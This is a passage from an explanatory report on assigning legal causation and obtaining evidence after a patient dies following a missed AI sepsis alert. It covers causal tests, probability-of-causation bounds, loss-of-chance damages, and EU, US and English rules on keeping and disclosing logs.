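If everything in the last column is true, all four candidates pass the test. Each failure was necessary for the death, because correcting any one of them would have prevented it. An investigator who expected the record to identify a single cause now has four, and the test does not rank them.

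Courts are used to cases in which several people's wrongs were each necessary for a harm. Each wrongdoer is commonly liable for all of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the Court of Appeal case *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (2011), an English family practice had referred a child to hospital two days late. The hospital then failed to treat her properly for almost three more days, and she was left with a permanent hip injury. The practice blamed the hospital, but the court refused to let successive wrongdoers escape liability by blaming each other, as Mackenzie explains in *clinical negligence*. It held that both had caused the injury, though one of the three judges dissented.

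A later act usually relieves earlier parties of liability only if it was intentional or reckless. A nurse's carelessness in closing an alert would therefore not normally relieve the managers or the developer of liability, even without the limit that California's vetoed AB 2575 would have placed on using a later act as a defense.

For the row about the threshold, the investigator must also decide what number to put in place of 60. If a careful committee would have chosen 58, the score of 57 would still not have set off an alert, so the managers' carelessness made no difference to this patient. Courts sometimes deal with this by asking whether the careless aspect of a decision, and not just the decision itself, was necessary for the harm. The design record may contain the estimates a careful committee would have used to choose the threshold.

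The row about the doctor depends on what one person would have done in a situation that never arose. *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority*, which the House of Lords decided in 1997, concerned a two-year-old boy who had two episodes of breathing trouble in a London hospital. Staff called a senior doctor after each, but she did not come. He then collapsed and suffered severe brain damage. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* recounts that everyone agreed she should have attended, and that only putting a tube into his airway before the collapse would have prevented the damage. She said she would not have done so even if she had come, and the trial judge believed her.

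The court also had to ask whether a competent doctor would have had to insert the tube. Otherwise, a doctor could escape liability by claiming that she would have made a second mistake. Some experts thought a competent doctor could have decided against the tube, and the family lost. In the sepsis case, an on-call doctor might say, "I would have waited for another blood test." An investigator would need to ask colleagues whether waiting would have been reasonable, since the phone log can only show that nobody called.

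### When neither failure was necessary

Every candidate fails the test if the facts change slightly. Suppose a faulty update from the developer stopped all alerts from reaching the nurses between midnight and 04:00, and by 04:00 nobody could have saved the patient.

The managers can correctly say that a threshold of 50 would have made no difference, because the alert would not have reached anyone, and the developer can say the same of a working connection, because there was no alert to deliver. Under the but-for test, therefore, neither of the two failures that left the patient without a warning caused the death.

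Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Hardly anyone accepts that neither fire caused the damage. Under the best-known alternative, the NESS test, which Wright (2001) defends, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. A score of 57, a threshold of 60 and the fact that the patient will get help only after an alert are together sufficient for the patient to get no help. They are not sufficient without the threshold of 60, so the threshold is a cause. The faulty update is also a cause by the same reasoning, applied to a different set of conditions.

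Courts hold both fire-starters liable, and Massachusetts has a separate jury instruction for such cases. They are less consistent when the wrongdoers removed a safeguard instead of starting a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes acts that stop something from preventing a harm as "double preventions", and raising an alert threshold fits the description. When two double preventions would each have been enough, courts mostly impose no liability on either party. This is understandable, because each fire contributed directly to the damage, whereas the patient died of an infection that the missing alert did not cause. But it would be unfair for the managers to escape only because the developer happened to fail on the same night. It is better to conclude that but-for causation is a poor guide to who should answer in such a case. A regulator or disciplinary body can question both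 parties about their own failures without deciding which failure mattered.

Cases with several sufficient causes, which the Massachusetts court called "exceedingly rare", are probably more common with alerts than with fires. An alert helps only if the score reaches the threshold, the message arrives, someone reads it and a doctor acts. If any one of these steps fails, the patient goes without help. So when two fail independently, each party can argue that the other failure alone would have left the patient without help.

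English courts have rejected one version of this excuse. In *Wright*, the family practice also argued that the hospital would have treated the child badly even if she had arrived on time. The court presumed that she would have received competent treatment, and found that the practice had not shown otherwise. It added that if the hospital had failed her after a prompt referral, she could have claimed compensation from the hospital. On this approach, the managers could not defend the threshold by saying that the nurse would have carelessly closed a 02:00 alert too.

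### The probability that the delay was necessary

So far the example has assumed that antibiotics before 07:00 would have saved the patient. In practice nobody knows this, and a civil court asks whether it is more likely than not. In a real case, *Bennett v. Collins* (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, 2025), a nurse practitioner discharged a 58-year-old man from an emergency department early one morning. He returned the next day, staff diagnosed sepsis that evening, and he died less than two days later. The nurse practitioner argued that it was speculative to say a different decision would have led to a better result. The court let the claim go ahead because a physician had given the opinion that proper care would, more likely than not, have prevented the fatal deterioration, but it did not decide whether that opinion was correct.

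Such an opinion should rest on data, and *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) works out what can be established from data. It defines the probability of necessity as the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both did occur. In the sepsis case, this is the probability that a patient who died after late treatment would have survived with early treatment.

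Suppose that 30% of patients like this one die if treatment is late and 20% if it is early, and that the figures come from a trial or something equally good. It is tempting to conclude that the delay caused a third of the deaths after late treatment, because 10 of every 30 would not have occurred. But the same figures fit very different populations:

| Type of patient | Population A | Population B |
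|---|---|---|
| Dies whether treatment is early or late | 20 | 0 |
| Dies only if treatment is late | 10 | 30 |
| Dies only if treatment is early | 0 | 20 |
| Survives either way | 70 | 50 |
| Deaths if all 100 get late treatment | 30 | 30 |
| Deaths if all 100 get early treatment | 20 | 20 |

The delay was necessary for 10 of the 30 deaths after late treatment in population A, and for all 30 in population B. No trial can distinguish between the two populations, because no patient gets both early and late treatment. Even a trial with a million patients would only give more precise death rates.

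The general formula follows from the same four types. Let *a* be the risk of death with late treatment, *b* the risk with early treatment, and *q* the share of patients who die only if treatment is late. Then *a* − *q* die either way, *b* − *a* + *q* die only if treatment is early, and 1 − *b* − *q* survive either way. None of these shares can be negative, so *q* is at least *a* − *b* and at most the smaller of *a* and 1 − *b*. Dividing by *a*, the share who die after late treatment, gives the range for the probability of necessity (PN):

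max(0, (*a* − *b*)/*a*) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − *b*)/*a*).

With *a* = 30% and *b* = 20%, the probability that the delay caused the harm is between one third and one. A court can't tell from this range whether the delay was more likely than not the cause, because one half lies inside it. The hospital's record of that night doesn't help, since it contains only the outcome that followed late treatment.

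If late treatment more than doubles the risk, the whole range lies above one half. With *a* = 30% and *b* = 10%, for example, the probability is at least two thirds. Courts have often used this doubling of risk as a criterion. Tian and Pearl show that it is conservative, because although unbiased data showing more than a doubling make causation more likely than not, causation may also be more likely than not when the increase is smaller.

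### What narrows the range

The range narrows to a single number if we make the stronger assumption that early treatment never kills anyone who would have survived with late treatment. Population B is hard to believe because it contains 20 patients whom early antibiotics would kill, and this assumption rules it out. Only population A is then possible, so the probability is exactly one third and the family would lose.

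This conclusion can hold even if the assumption isn't exactly true. For the probability to exceed one half, more than 15 of every 100 patients would have to die only if treatment is late, which would require more than 5 to die only if it is early. An expert on antibiotics can probably say, from medical knowledge rather than from the log, whether early treatment kills more than one patient in 20. That is a much easier question than whether early treatment would have saved this patient.

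Combining trial results with ordinary hospital records can also narrow the range, and here logs are very useful. Suppose the hospital's logs cover 100 patients with sepsis, and that a trial on similar patients found the death rates of 30% and 20%:

| Treatment at the hospital | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 16 |
| Late | 50 | 10 |

The logs show that 32% of the early group died and 20% of the late group, but this doesn't mean that delay is harmless, because staff probably treated the sickest patients first. According to the trial, about 20 of the 100 patients would have died if all had received early treatment. The early group already accounts for 16 of these deaths, which leaves 4 for the late group. Since 10 of the late group died, the delay was necessary for at least 6 of those 10 deaths, or 60%, which answers the court's question.

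Tian and Pearl describe an invented lawsuit over a drug. Based on the trial data alone, the chance that the drug caused a death appears to be 12.5%, but adding data on people who chose to take it raises the figure to 100%.

A few more or fewer deaths could change these results substantially, as could differences between the trial's patients and the hospital's. If two fewer patients in the early group had died, the 60% would fall to 40%. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved that the known bounds are the tightest that trial and observational data allow, even with more than two treatments or outcomes. An investigator could therefore compare several lengths of delay, but would need knowledge beyond these data to narrow the bounds.

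Data on similar patients supply some of that knowledge. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower bounds by using measurements of patients' characteristics, and Shu, Lei and Li (2026), in *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, extended such results to more than two treatments or outcomes. They also use measurements of what happens between cause and effect. Suppose that half the patients had low blood pressure at 02:00:

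| Patients | Death risk, late treatment | Death risk, early treatment | Lowest possible probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 36% | 16% | 56% |
| Normal blood pressure | 24% | 24% | 0% |
| Everyone | 30% | 20% | 33% |

If the patient had low blood pressure, the court can now find that the delay was more likely than not the cause. A complete log matters here because it shows which group the patient belonged to. However, every patient belongs to many groups, and the lawyers on each side will look for the one that helps their case. Figures from small groups are also unreliable. With 100 low-pressure patients on each treatment, the difference of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

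Judges do not always insist on such calculations. In *Schembri v Marshall* (2020), a family doctor had failed to send a woman with a blood clot in her lungs to hospital. Nobody could prove exactly which treatment would have saved her, but the Court of Appeal accepted that a judge could find, on the evidence as a whole, that she would have survived. This approach seems sensible when survival with prompt care is very likely, but it is less helpful when a fifth of patients die even with early treatment and the disputed delay raises the death rate by only ten percentage points.

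### Re-running the software

An investigator with a working copy of the software can test some what-if questions directly, as with version 4.2 and its score of 63. This is unusually good evidence, because nobody can rerun a nurse's decision or the course of a patient's illness.

Rerunning the software can prove that an alert would have fired at 02:00, but not that anyone would have acted on it. In the Penda trial, clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that experts later reviewed. An old American case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is similar. A crewman fell off a tug that had no life preserver, and drowned. Even with one on board, someone would have had to think of it, throw it in time and get it close enough for him to reach.

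Each uncertain step lowers the probability that a different threshold would have saved the patient. Suppose staff acted promptly on 60% of true alerts at night, and there is a 60% chance that the patient would have survived without the delay. If the two are independent, the probability that a threshold of 50 would have saved the patient is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. A court that considered each step separately would find both more likely than not, even though they probably aren't both true.

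The family's claim might still succeed under the rule in *Wright*. If the hospital may not rely on its own staff's carelessness, the court should leave out the alerts that staff carelessly ignored. If staff were careless every time they ignored an alert, the probability returns to 60%. But some nurses examine a patient, find no sign of sepsis and reasonably decide to wait, and the court should still count those cases. The hospital's logs can show how often staff responded to earlier alerts, but someone has to judge which of the missing responses were careless. Lawmakers can also help the family with presumptions, which change who has to prove causation but add no evidence about it.

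### Compensation for a lost chance

Some courts avoid the all-or-nothing question by compensating patients for a lost chance. Pressman (2026), in *Probabilistic Tort Law*, gives the example of a patient who has a 60% risk of dying even with proper care. If negligence raises the risk to 100% and the patient dies, the family cannot show that the negligence more likely than not caused the death. Doctors would then owe nothing for careless treatment of their sickest patients. Under the loss-of-chance doctrine, the family recovers 40% of full damages.

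Pressman cites a 2015 survey in which 24 American states had adopted some version of the doctrine and 17 had rejected it. England rejects it for medical negligence. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a late diagnosis had roughly halved a patient's 45% chance of avoiding a deterioration. The House of Lords ruled against him because he would probably have deteriorated anyway.

Courts that award partial damages also have to choose a formula. Suppose full damages for the sepsis death are $1 million and the risks are again 30% and 20%. Most courts subtract the lower risk from the higher and would award 10%, or $100,000. Simons (2023), in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, argues that courts should divide the added risk by the total risk, which gives a third, or about $333,000, because the court already knows the patient died and should therefore ignore the patients who survive.

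The total compensation supports Simons's use of division. If the hospital negligently treats 100 such patients late, 30 die, ten of them because of the delay, and those ten deaths amount to $10 million in harm. Under subtraction, the hospital pays 30 families $100,000 each, or $3 million, while under division it pays the full $10 million. However, his fraction equals the lower bound in Tian and Pearl's formula, so it is exactly right only if early treatment would not have killed anyone.

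*So You're Telling Me There's a Chance*, a law review article on Nebraska, quotes critics who complain that the doctrine lets patients recover damages without proving that the doctor caused their injury.

Supporters usually reply that the injury is the lost chance itself, which the family can prove. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide many US courts, takes this view in drafts of its work on medical malpractice, which its members approved in May 2024. Simons supports partial damages but rejects this reasoning because it would also support claims by patients who lost a chance and then recovered. He would instead make an explicit exception to the usual standard of proof.

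Partial damages are also the wrong amount for almost every family. In the example, the ten families whose relatives died because of the delay get too little, and the other twenty get money for deaths that the delay did not cause. This is still better than paying nothing to all thirty, as long as nobody can tell the two groups apart. But the court has awarded damages for a risk without finding out whether the delay killed this patient, so an award is not evidence that the second premise holds.

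Pressman also criticizes the doctrine because nobody has found a convincing reason to limit it to medical malpractice. He would extend it to all tort cases and reduce damages when causation is likely but uncertain. The present limit matters for decision support because a claim against a developer may count as product liability, where courts generally don't award damages for a lost chance. Pressman cites a woman whose contraceptive device raised her risk of pelvic disease from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%. She developed the disease and received nothing. If the nurse's carelessness and a fault in the sepsis score each raised the risk of death from 20% to 30%, the family might recover part of its loss for the nurse's carelessness but nothing for the fault in the score. Its lawyers would therefore have a financial reason to concentrate on the nurse, even if the developer was more at fault.

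## Legal duties to keep and disclose records

The evidence available to the family's lawyers also affects whether they focus on the nurse or the developer. This report has so far assumed that an investigator can read everything about the sepsis night. In a real dispute, the hospital and the developer hold the files and can withhold them unless the law requires disclosure.

The law can impose three separate duties, and it often imposes one without the others:

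| Duty | Who usually owes it | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Create a record | The developer, by building logging into the software, and the hospital, by documenting care | Regulators |
| Keep the record | Whoever controls it | Regulators, and the other side once a lawsuit is likely |
| Hand it over | The developer, the hospital, or both | Sometimes the hospital's staff, sometimes a regulator, and patients mostly through a court |

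### What the EU will require software to log

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the developer and the hospital monitor it in use.

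Article 12 lists the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those fields are the time of each use, the database searched, the matching input and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for medical software, so the developer of a sepsis alert tool could log the alerts and leave out every score below the threshold. That would fit badly with the article's purpose, since missed cases are among the main risks a log should reveal, but a regulator would have to argue that the purpose requires recording those scores.

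Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that left its nurses no time to check an alert would have trouble meeting the oversight requirement. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but injured patients receive none of that money.

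A hospital must also warn the developer and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. In the sepsis case, the forty comments about beta-blockers might have triggered this duty even though nobody had read them, because the same article required the hospital to monitor the system.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028 and to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes software for sorting emergency patients by urgency, from 2 December 2027.

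The rules do not apply to software already on the market by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. If a private hospital installs a sepsis score in 2027 and the developer never redesigns it, the logging rule may never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a redesign, which could cover systems in many public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities.

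The 2028 date may not hold for medical devices either. The AI Act divides product laws into two lists. It applies alongside the laws on the first list. It mostly doesn't apply directly to products covered by the second, where the product laws are supposed to incorporate its requirements. The July amendments moved machinery to the second list but left medical devices on the first, which Morgan Lewis regrets in *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026).

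A separate reform of device law could still change this. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove overlapping requirements in the AI Act and device law, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The Commission would instead write rules adapted to medical AI. The full Parliament expects to vote in mid-December, and negotiations with member states would follow.

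MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* presents the industry's case for regulating medical AI entirely under device law. It argues that a company that makes cancer-detection software already has to prove that it works and monitor it after sale, so a second assessment would repeat the first. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) responded to an earlier version of this idea, under which medical AI would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk duties. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, also warns of new risks to patients, though its members have a commercial interest in more testing.

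The industry's argument about duplication is right for testing but doesn't extend to a hospital's logs, because device law places few duties on hospitals. The July amendments require the Commission to carry the Act's technical requirements and the developer's duty to keep logs over into machinery law, but they don't mention Article 26. If lawmakers copied this approach for medical devices, the hospital's duties under that article to oversee the software and keep its logs could disappear. The health committee seems to have noticed the problem, since it wants rules on documentation and human oversight for health institutions.

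### Six months of logs and years to sue

The AI Act requires developers (Article 19) and hospitals (Article 26) to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws require a different period. The developer must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Two years after a patient's death, an investigator might therefore be able to read how the developer tested the software, but the logs of what it calculated for that patient may have been deleted.

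Patients usually have much longer than six months to sue. In Germany the ordinary limit is three years, counted from the end of the year in which the patient or family learned the relevant facts. In France it is ten years for medical injuries. Suppose the sepsis patient dies in Germany on 1 March 2029 and the family learns the facts that year. If no other law applied, the hospital could delete the log on 1 September 2029, more than three years before the claim expired at the end of 2032.

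Other laws often require hospitals to keep part of the evidence. German hospitals must keep patient records for ten years after treatment ends. If a hospital fails to record an essential medical step, or loses the record, German courts presume that the step did not happen. So if the nurse examined the patient at 04:45 but wrote nothing down, the hospital would have to prove that the examination took place. The 05:00 alert probably belongs in the patient's record, since a nurse responded to it. It is much less clear that a score of 57 belongs there, because no one opened the chart to see it.

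A hospital can't easily justify deleting records after six months by citing storage costs. If it scores 500 patients every 15 minutes and each entry takes up two kilobytes, it produces 48,000 entries a day, or about 35 gigabytes a year. Ten years of scores would fit on an ordinary disk. Images and long conversations with a language model need far more space, but the hospital already stores its images.

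Privacy is a better reason to delete logs. EU data protection law forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it, and a log of every click is a detailed record of how each nurse works. But the same law also treats pursuing or defending legal claims as a reason to keep data. A hospital can keep old logs under restricted access until the time for a claim has passed. The Act requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so six months seems too short for software whose mistakes can kill patients.

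### Evidence in European product liability cases

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive contains the stronger duty to disclose evidence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Under the new rules, software is a product, including AI software that a hospital uses over the internet. A developer is liable if a defect in its software injures someone, even if the developer was not careless.

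A patient's family would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the software was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. For the sepsis score, the family might present an expert's opinion that beta-blockers can mask a fast pulse and ask for the developer's tests on patients who took them. If the test results were ordinary, the developer would lose more by refusing to disclose them than it would gain by keeping them hidden.

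The presumption of a defect doesn't establish that the defect caused the death. A court can also presume causation, for example if the software was defective and the harm is typical of that defect. It can presume the defect or the causal link if the family shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the Directive, breaking the AI Act's logging rule can also count against a developer in court. Software that breaks a mandatory safety requirement is presumed defective if the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, specifically include products without legally required logging functions in this rule. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a developer who leaves out logging could therefore have to prove that its software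 was not defective without the logs that would help it do so.

A developer that keeps a log for six months and then deletes it faces no such clear penalty. The court can order the developer to disclose only evidence it still has, so a developer that follows a lawful deletion schedule probably isn't withholding anything. National courts will have to decide whether deleting a log soon after a known death counts as a refusal to disclose.

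The duty to disclose also falls mainly on the developer. A hospital that uses someone else's software isn't its manufacturer, and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the family sues the developer but the hospital has the log, the family needs a national rule to obtain it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order both developers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

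Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. Until a country does so, a patient there can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't create a disclosure procedure that national law excludes.

### American disclosure rules for predictive software

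The main US federal disclosure rule for predictive decision support, HTI-1, covered the design record. This 2024 rule, which also created the feedback export, required developers of certified health record software to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool. These included the tool's intended patients and users, uses to avoid, the data used to build it, how well it performed in outside tests, and how often the developer checked and updated it. People often call a document containing this information a model card.

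*Decision support interventions* explains that the duty applied to any predictive tool a developer supplied as part of its certified product, even if another company had built it. A hospital that bought a sepsis score separately and connected it to its records could not rely on the rule. Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools, and HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that they had to disclose their risk management publicly. The model cards went to selected users at the hospital, and patients had no right to them.

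HTI-5, the deregulatory rule of 28 October 2026, removes both duties. National Law Review lists the deleted provisions, which cover support for the source attributes, users' ability to view and edit them, and risk management. ONC removed them partly because developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with the disclosures. The agency also wants developers to spend less time on certification and more on new products. According to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), the government expects the whole rule to save more than $1.5 billion.

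Hospitals objected that someone still has to vet the software. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the proposal drew more than 6,400 comments, and that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were. Other commenters warned that hospitals might have to pay extra for functions they had been receiving. ONC replied that customers were probably already paying for these functions and might now see what each one costs. But Legal 500 points out that ONC assumed in its cost analysis that developers would invest their savings rather than lower their prices.

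ONC's evidence of low use by clinicians is a fair reason to doubt that model cards make bedside care safer. It was also a reason to give the cards to other readers, but a weak reason to abolish them. A nurse responding to an alert at 05:00 won't read 31 facts about the model, but the committee that buys the software can read them months earlier. After a death, the card is also evidence of what the hospital knew. If it warned against using the score on patients who take beta-blockers, the hospital could hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable. Without a card, the hospital can say that it was never told about the problem, and the developer can say that nobody asked about it.

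California will restore some of this information. From 1 January 2027, SB 503 requires developers of AI decision support to describe its intended uses and foreseeable risks to the organisations that use it. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* lists the accompanying documentation, which includes:

- summaries of the training data and of how well they represent different groups of patients
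- how the developer evaluated the software's performance and limitations
- the expected outputs, and how the hospital should use and monitor the software

The developer must supply the documentation on request or at the first sale, whichever comes earlier, and again after material updates. Developers and hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify software that could disadvantage patients because of a protected characteristic, such as race, and must take reasonable steps to reduce the effect. Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome the documentation because developers are generally unwilling to provide it.

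SB 503 is mainly about bias, so its documents may not cover a fault like the one with beta-blockers. It also doesn't require anyone to log individual decisions. It will help accountability mainly by giving California hospitals the developer's monitoring advice in writing. If the developer recommended checking the score's accuracy every three months and the hospital never did, a court could see both facts.

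When the FDA regulates software as a device, its manufacturer must also keep files of complaints. Hospitals have ten working days to report to the agency and the manufacturer any death in which a device may have played a part. According to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*, the agency's January 2026 guidance probably lets developers sell more AI decision support without FDA review. These duties don't apply to exempt software either.

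### Getting the audit trail

Patients who sue an American hospital can obtain much more than any of these rules provides. Their lawyers often ask for the electronic health record's audit trail, which lists who opened, entered or changed what, and when. Federal privacy law requires hospitals to record activity in systems that contain patient data. The certification rules also require health record software to protect its audit log from tampering and to produce reports from it. EIN Presswire's *ATSP/ONC proposes deregulatory actions, withdraws HTI-2 proposals* reported that the proposed version of HTI-5 would drop the audit-report requirement. The final rule, however, kept the privacy and security criteria.

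New York courts have allowed patients to obtain audit trails without reason to suspect that someone altered the chart, although hospitals sometimes argue that such suspicion is necessary. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), the plaintiff wanted to know how far an attending physician had been involved in a patient's emergency care. The court ordered the hospital to produce the audit trail because it would show who had looked at the record and when. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), an appeals court reversed a trial judge's refusal of a similar request about care after an operation, because the trail was likely to contain information about that care and the request covered only the period immediately after the surgery.

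In the sepsis case, the audit trail would show that nobody opened the chart at 02:00 and that the nurse's account closed the alert at 05:01. It might also show whether anyone looked at the patient's blood results in between, or rewrote a nursing note after the death. But the audit trail is part of the health record system, and the sepsis model may run on another company's computers. The family might therefore get a complete list of the nurse's clicks without the score of 57. The family's lawyers would need to know that a separate log exists and request it specifically.

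American courts also expect parties to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. In federal court, if electronic evidence is permanently lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, the judge can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. The judge can tell a jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. Most malpractice cases are in state courts, where the rules vary. The EU's presumption is easier to trigger in one respect, because it applies whatever the developer's motive for failing to disclose evidence it holds.

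The duty to preserve records starts too late to save every log. A death after a missed alert should put the hospital on notice, but the developer may not hear about the death for a year. By then, the developer could have deleted the scores under its ordinary retention schedule. A hospital that expects a dispute should therefore tell the developer immediately to keep the log, and their contract should require the developer to comply.

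### What privilege shields

Patients may be unable to obtain evidence that still exists because of privilege, a legal right to withhold certain communications even when they are relevant. The best-known privilege protects legal advice. In American health care, most states also protect some records of peer review, in which clinicians assess each other's work. A federal law of 2005 protects "patient safety work product", which includes reports that a hospital prepares for an outside patient safety organisation. These organisations collect reports from many hospitals to learn from errors.

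These protections exist because people report mistakes more openly if the report can't be used against them or their colleagues. The federal protection doesn't cover original patient records, so a hospital can't hide a chart by sending a copy to a safety organisation. Protection is uncertain for documents about an incident that aren't part of the chart.

Courts have disagreed about whether hospitals must disclose incident reports. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the family of a patient with severe neurological injuries asked for the hospital's reports of adverse incidents, which Florida's constitution entitles patients to see. The hospital argued that federal law protected the reports from disclosure because it had placed them in its patient safety system. The state's supreme court ruled for the family. A year later, in *Daley v. Teruel*, an Illinois appeals court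 allowed a hospital to withhold incident reports that it had prepared for its patient safety organisation.

The status of the forty comments in the sepsis case could therefore depend on where the hospital sent them. The family could probably get them if they stayed in the alert software, but the hospital would have a much better argument for refusing if it had collected all such comments in a protected safety system from the start. Some states might also protect the minutes of the committee that raised the threshold to 60, if the committee counts as a peer-review body. Privilege covers the document but not the underlying facts, so the family could still ask a manager under oath why the threshold changed.

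English law limits when hospitals can withhold an internal investigation. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a widow asked for the railway's internal report on the collision that killed her husband. The railway had prepared it to prevent further accidents and to help its lawyers. The House of Lords ordered disclosure because preparing for litigation was not the report's dominant purpose. Under that test, a hospital that reviews a sepsis death mainly to make the ward safer will usually have to show the family its report.

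That is probably better for the family but may make staff less candid. A reasonable compromise would protect what a nurse tells a safety investigator in confidence, but not the software's settings or the decision to approve them. A committee that chooses an alert threshold is running a service for every patient in the hospital, not confessing an error, so it should be willing to explain its choice.

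### Hazard logs in England

England has a more developed system for creating the design record. In its public health service, the clinical safety standard DCB0129 applies to developers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to organisations that deploy it. Under the 2018 versions, the developer and the deploying organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management, and maintain a hazard log throughout the software's life. Each must also write a safety case, a report presenting the evidence and argument that the software is acceptably safe. The developer gives its safety case to the hospital, which builds on it for local use.

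A hazard log lists what could go wrong. An invented entry for the sepsis score could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient with sepsis gets no alert |
| Possible causes | Score below 60; missing blood results; display fault |
| Possible harm | Late antibiotics; death |
| Controls | Regular checks by nurses; monthly review of patients who scored 50 to 59 |
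| Remaining risk | About 20 of every 50 patients with sepsis get no alert |
| Accepted by | Clinical safety officer, with date and reasons |

If the hospital had written this entry before the change, an investigator wouldn't have to guess whether the managers understood the risk. DCB0160 also requires the hospital to reassess safety when it modifies the system, so raising the threshold should have prompted a new entry. And if the log lists the monthly review as a control but the review never took place, the hospital failed to carry out a control that it had itself recorded.

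The value of a hazard log depends on how carefully someone has thought about the risks. Someone can copy a generic list from the developer, rate every remaining risk as acceptable and sign it. The standards also don't set out what the software must record about each decision, so an English hospital could have an excellent hazard log entry about missed alerts but no record of the score at 02:00.

Neither standard gives patients a right to see the hazard log. Patients can request it from a public hospital under freedom of information law, though the hospital may withhold commercially sensitive parts, or they can seek it in a lawsuit. English courts can order disclosure before a claim begins and, once it has begun, can order it from someone who isn't a party, so a family suing a hospital over AI software could ask the court to make the developer produce its log. A duty of candour also requires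 English hospitals to tell the patient or family what happened in a serious safety incident and apologise, but it doesn't require them to include the logs.

### Who controls the evidence

The evidence about the sepsis night is spread across several files, and some are much easier to get than others. For a family suing in the United States, the position might be:

| Evidence | Who holds it | Main obstacle |
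|---|---|---|
| The nurse's log-in and click | Hospital | Few, since courts often order audit trails |
| The score of 57 at 02:00 | Hospital, or the developer if it runs the model | The family may not know it exists, or a deletion schedule may have erased it |
| The forty comments | Hospital | Possible privilege for safety reports |
| The committee's reasons for choosing 60 | Hospital | Possible peer-review privilege |
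| Test results for patients on beta-blockers | Developer | Trade secrets, and a subpoena if the family hasn't sued the developer |

Evidence about the nurse is the easiest to obtain, and evidence about the people who chose and built the software is the hardest. A court that sees only the evidence in the top row will learn exactly what the nurse did within a minute of the alert, but very little about why a score of 57 alerted nobody. More detailed logging could worsen this imbalance if the extra detail covers only clinicians' clicks.

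The AI Act requires developers and hospitals to keep only the logs they control. If the sepsis model runs on the developer's servers, the hospital may have no log to keep and must ask the developer, which could be its opponent in court, for the evidence. The health record system that displayed the alert may come from a third company, which may be neither the developer nor the deployer of the model. Each could comply with its own duty while no one has the complete decision record.

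Developers have legitimate reasons not to open their systems to every customer, since a full log might reveal how the model works or contain other hospitals' data. But these reasons don't apply to the inputs, version, score and display for one patient at one hospital. A contract can require the developer to send those to the hospital as they arise, which also removes the developer's temptation to edit them later. A court can appoint an independent expert to examine the model itself under a confidentiality order.

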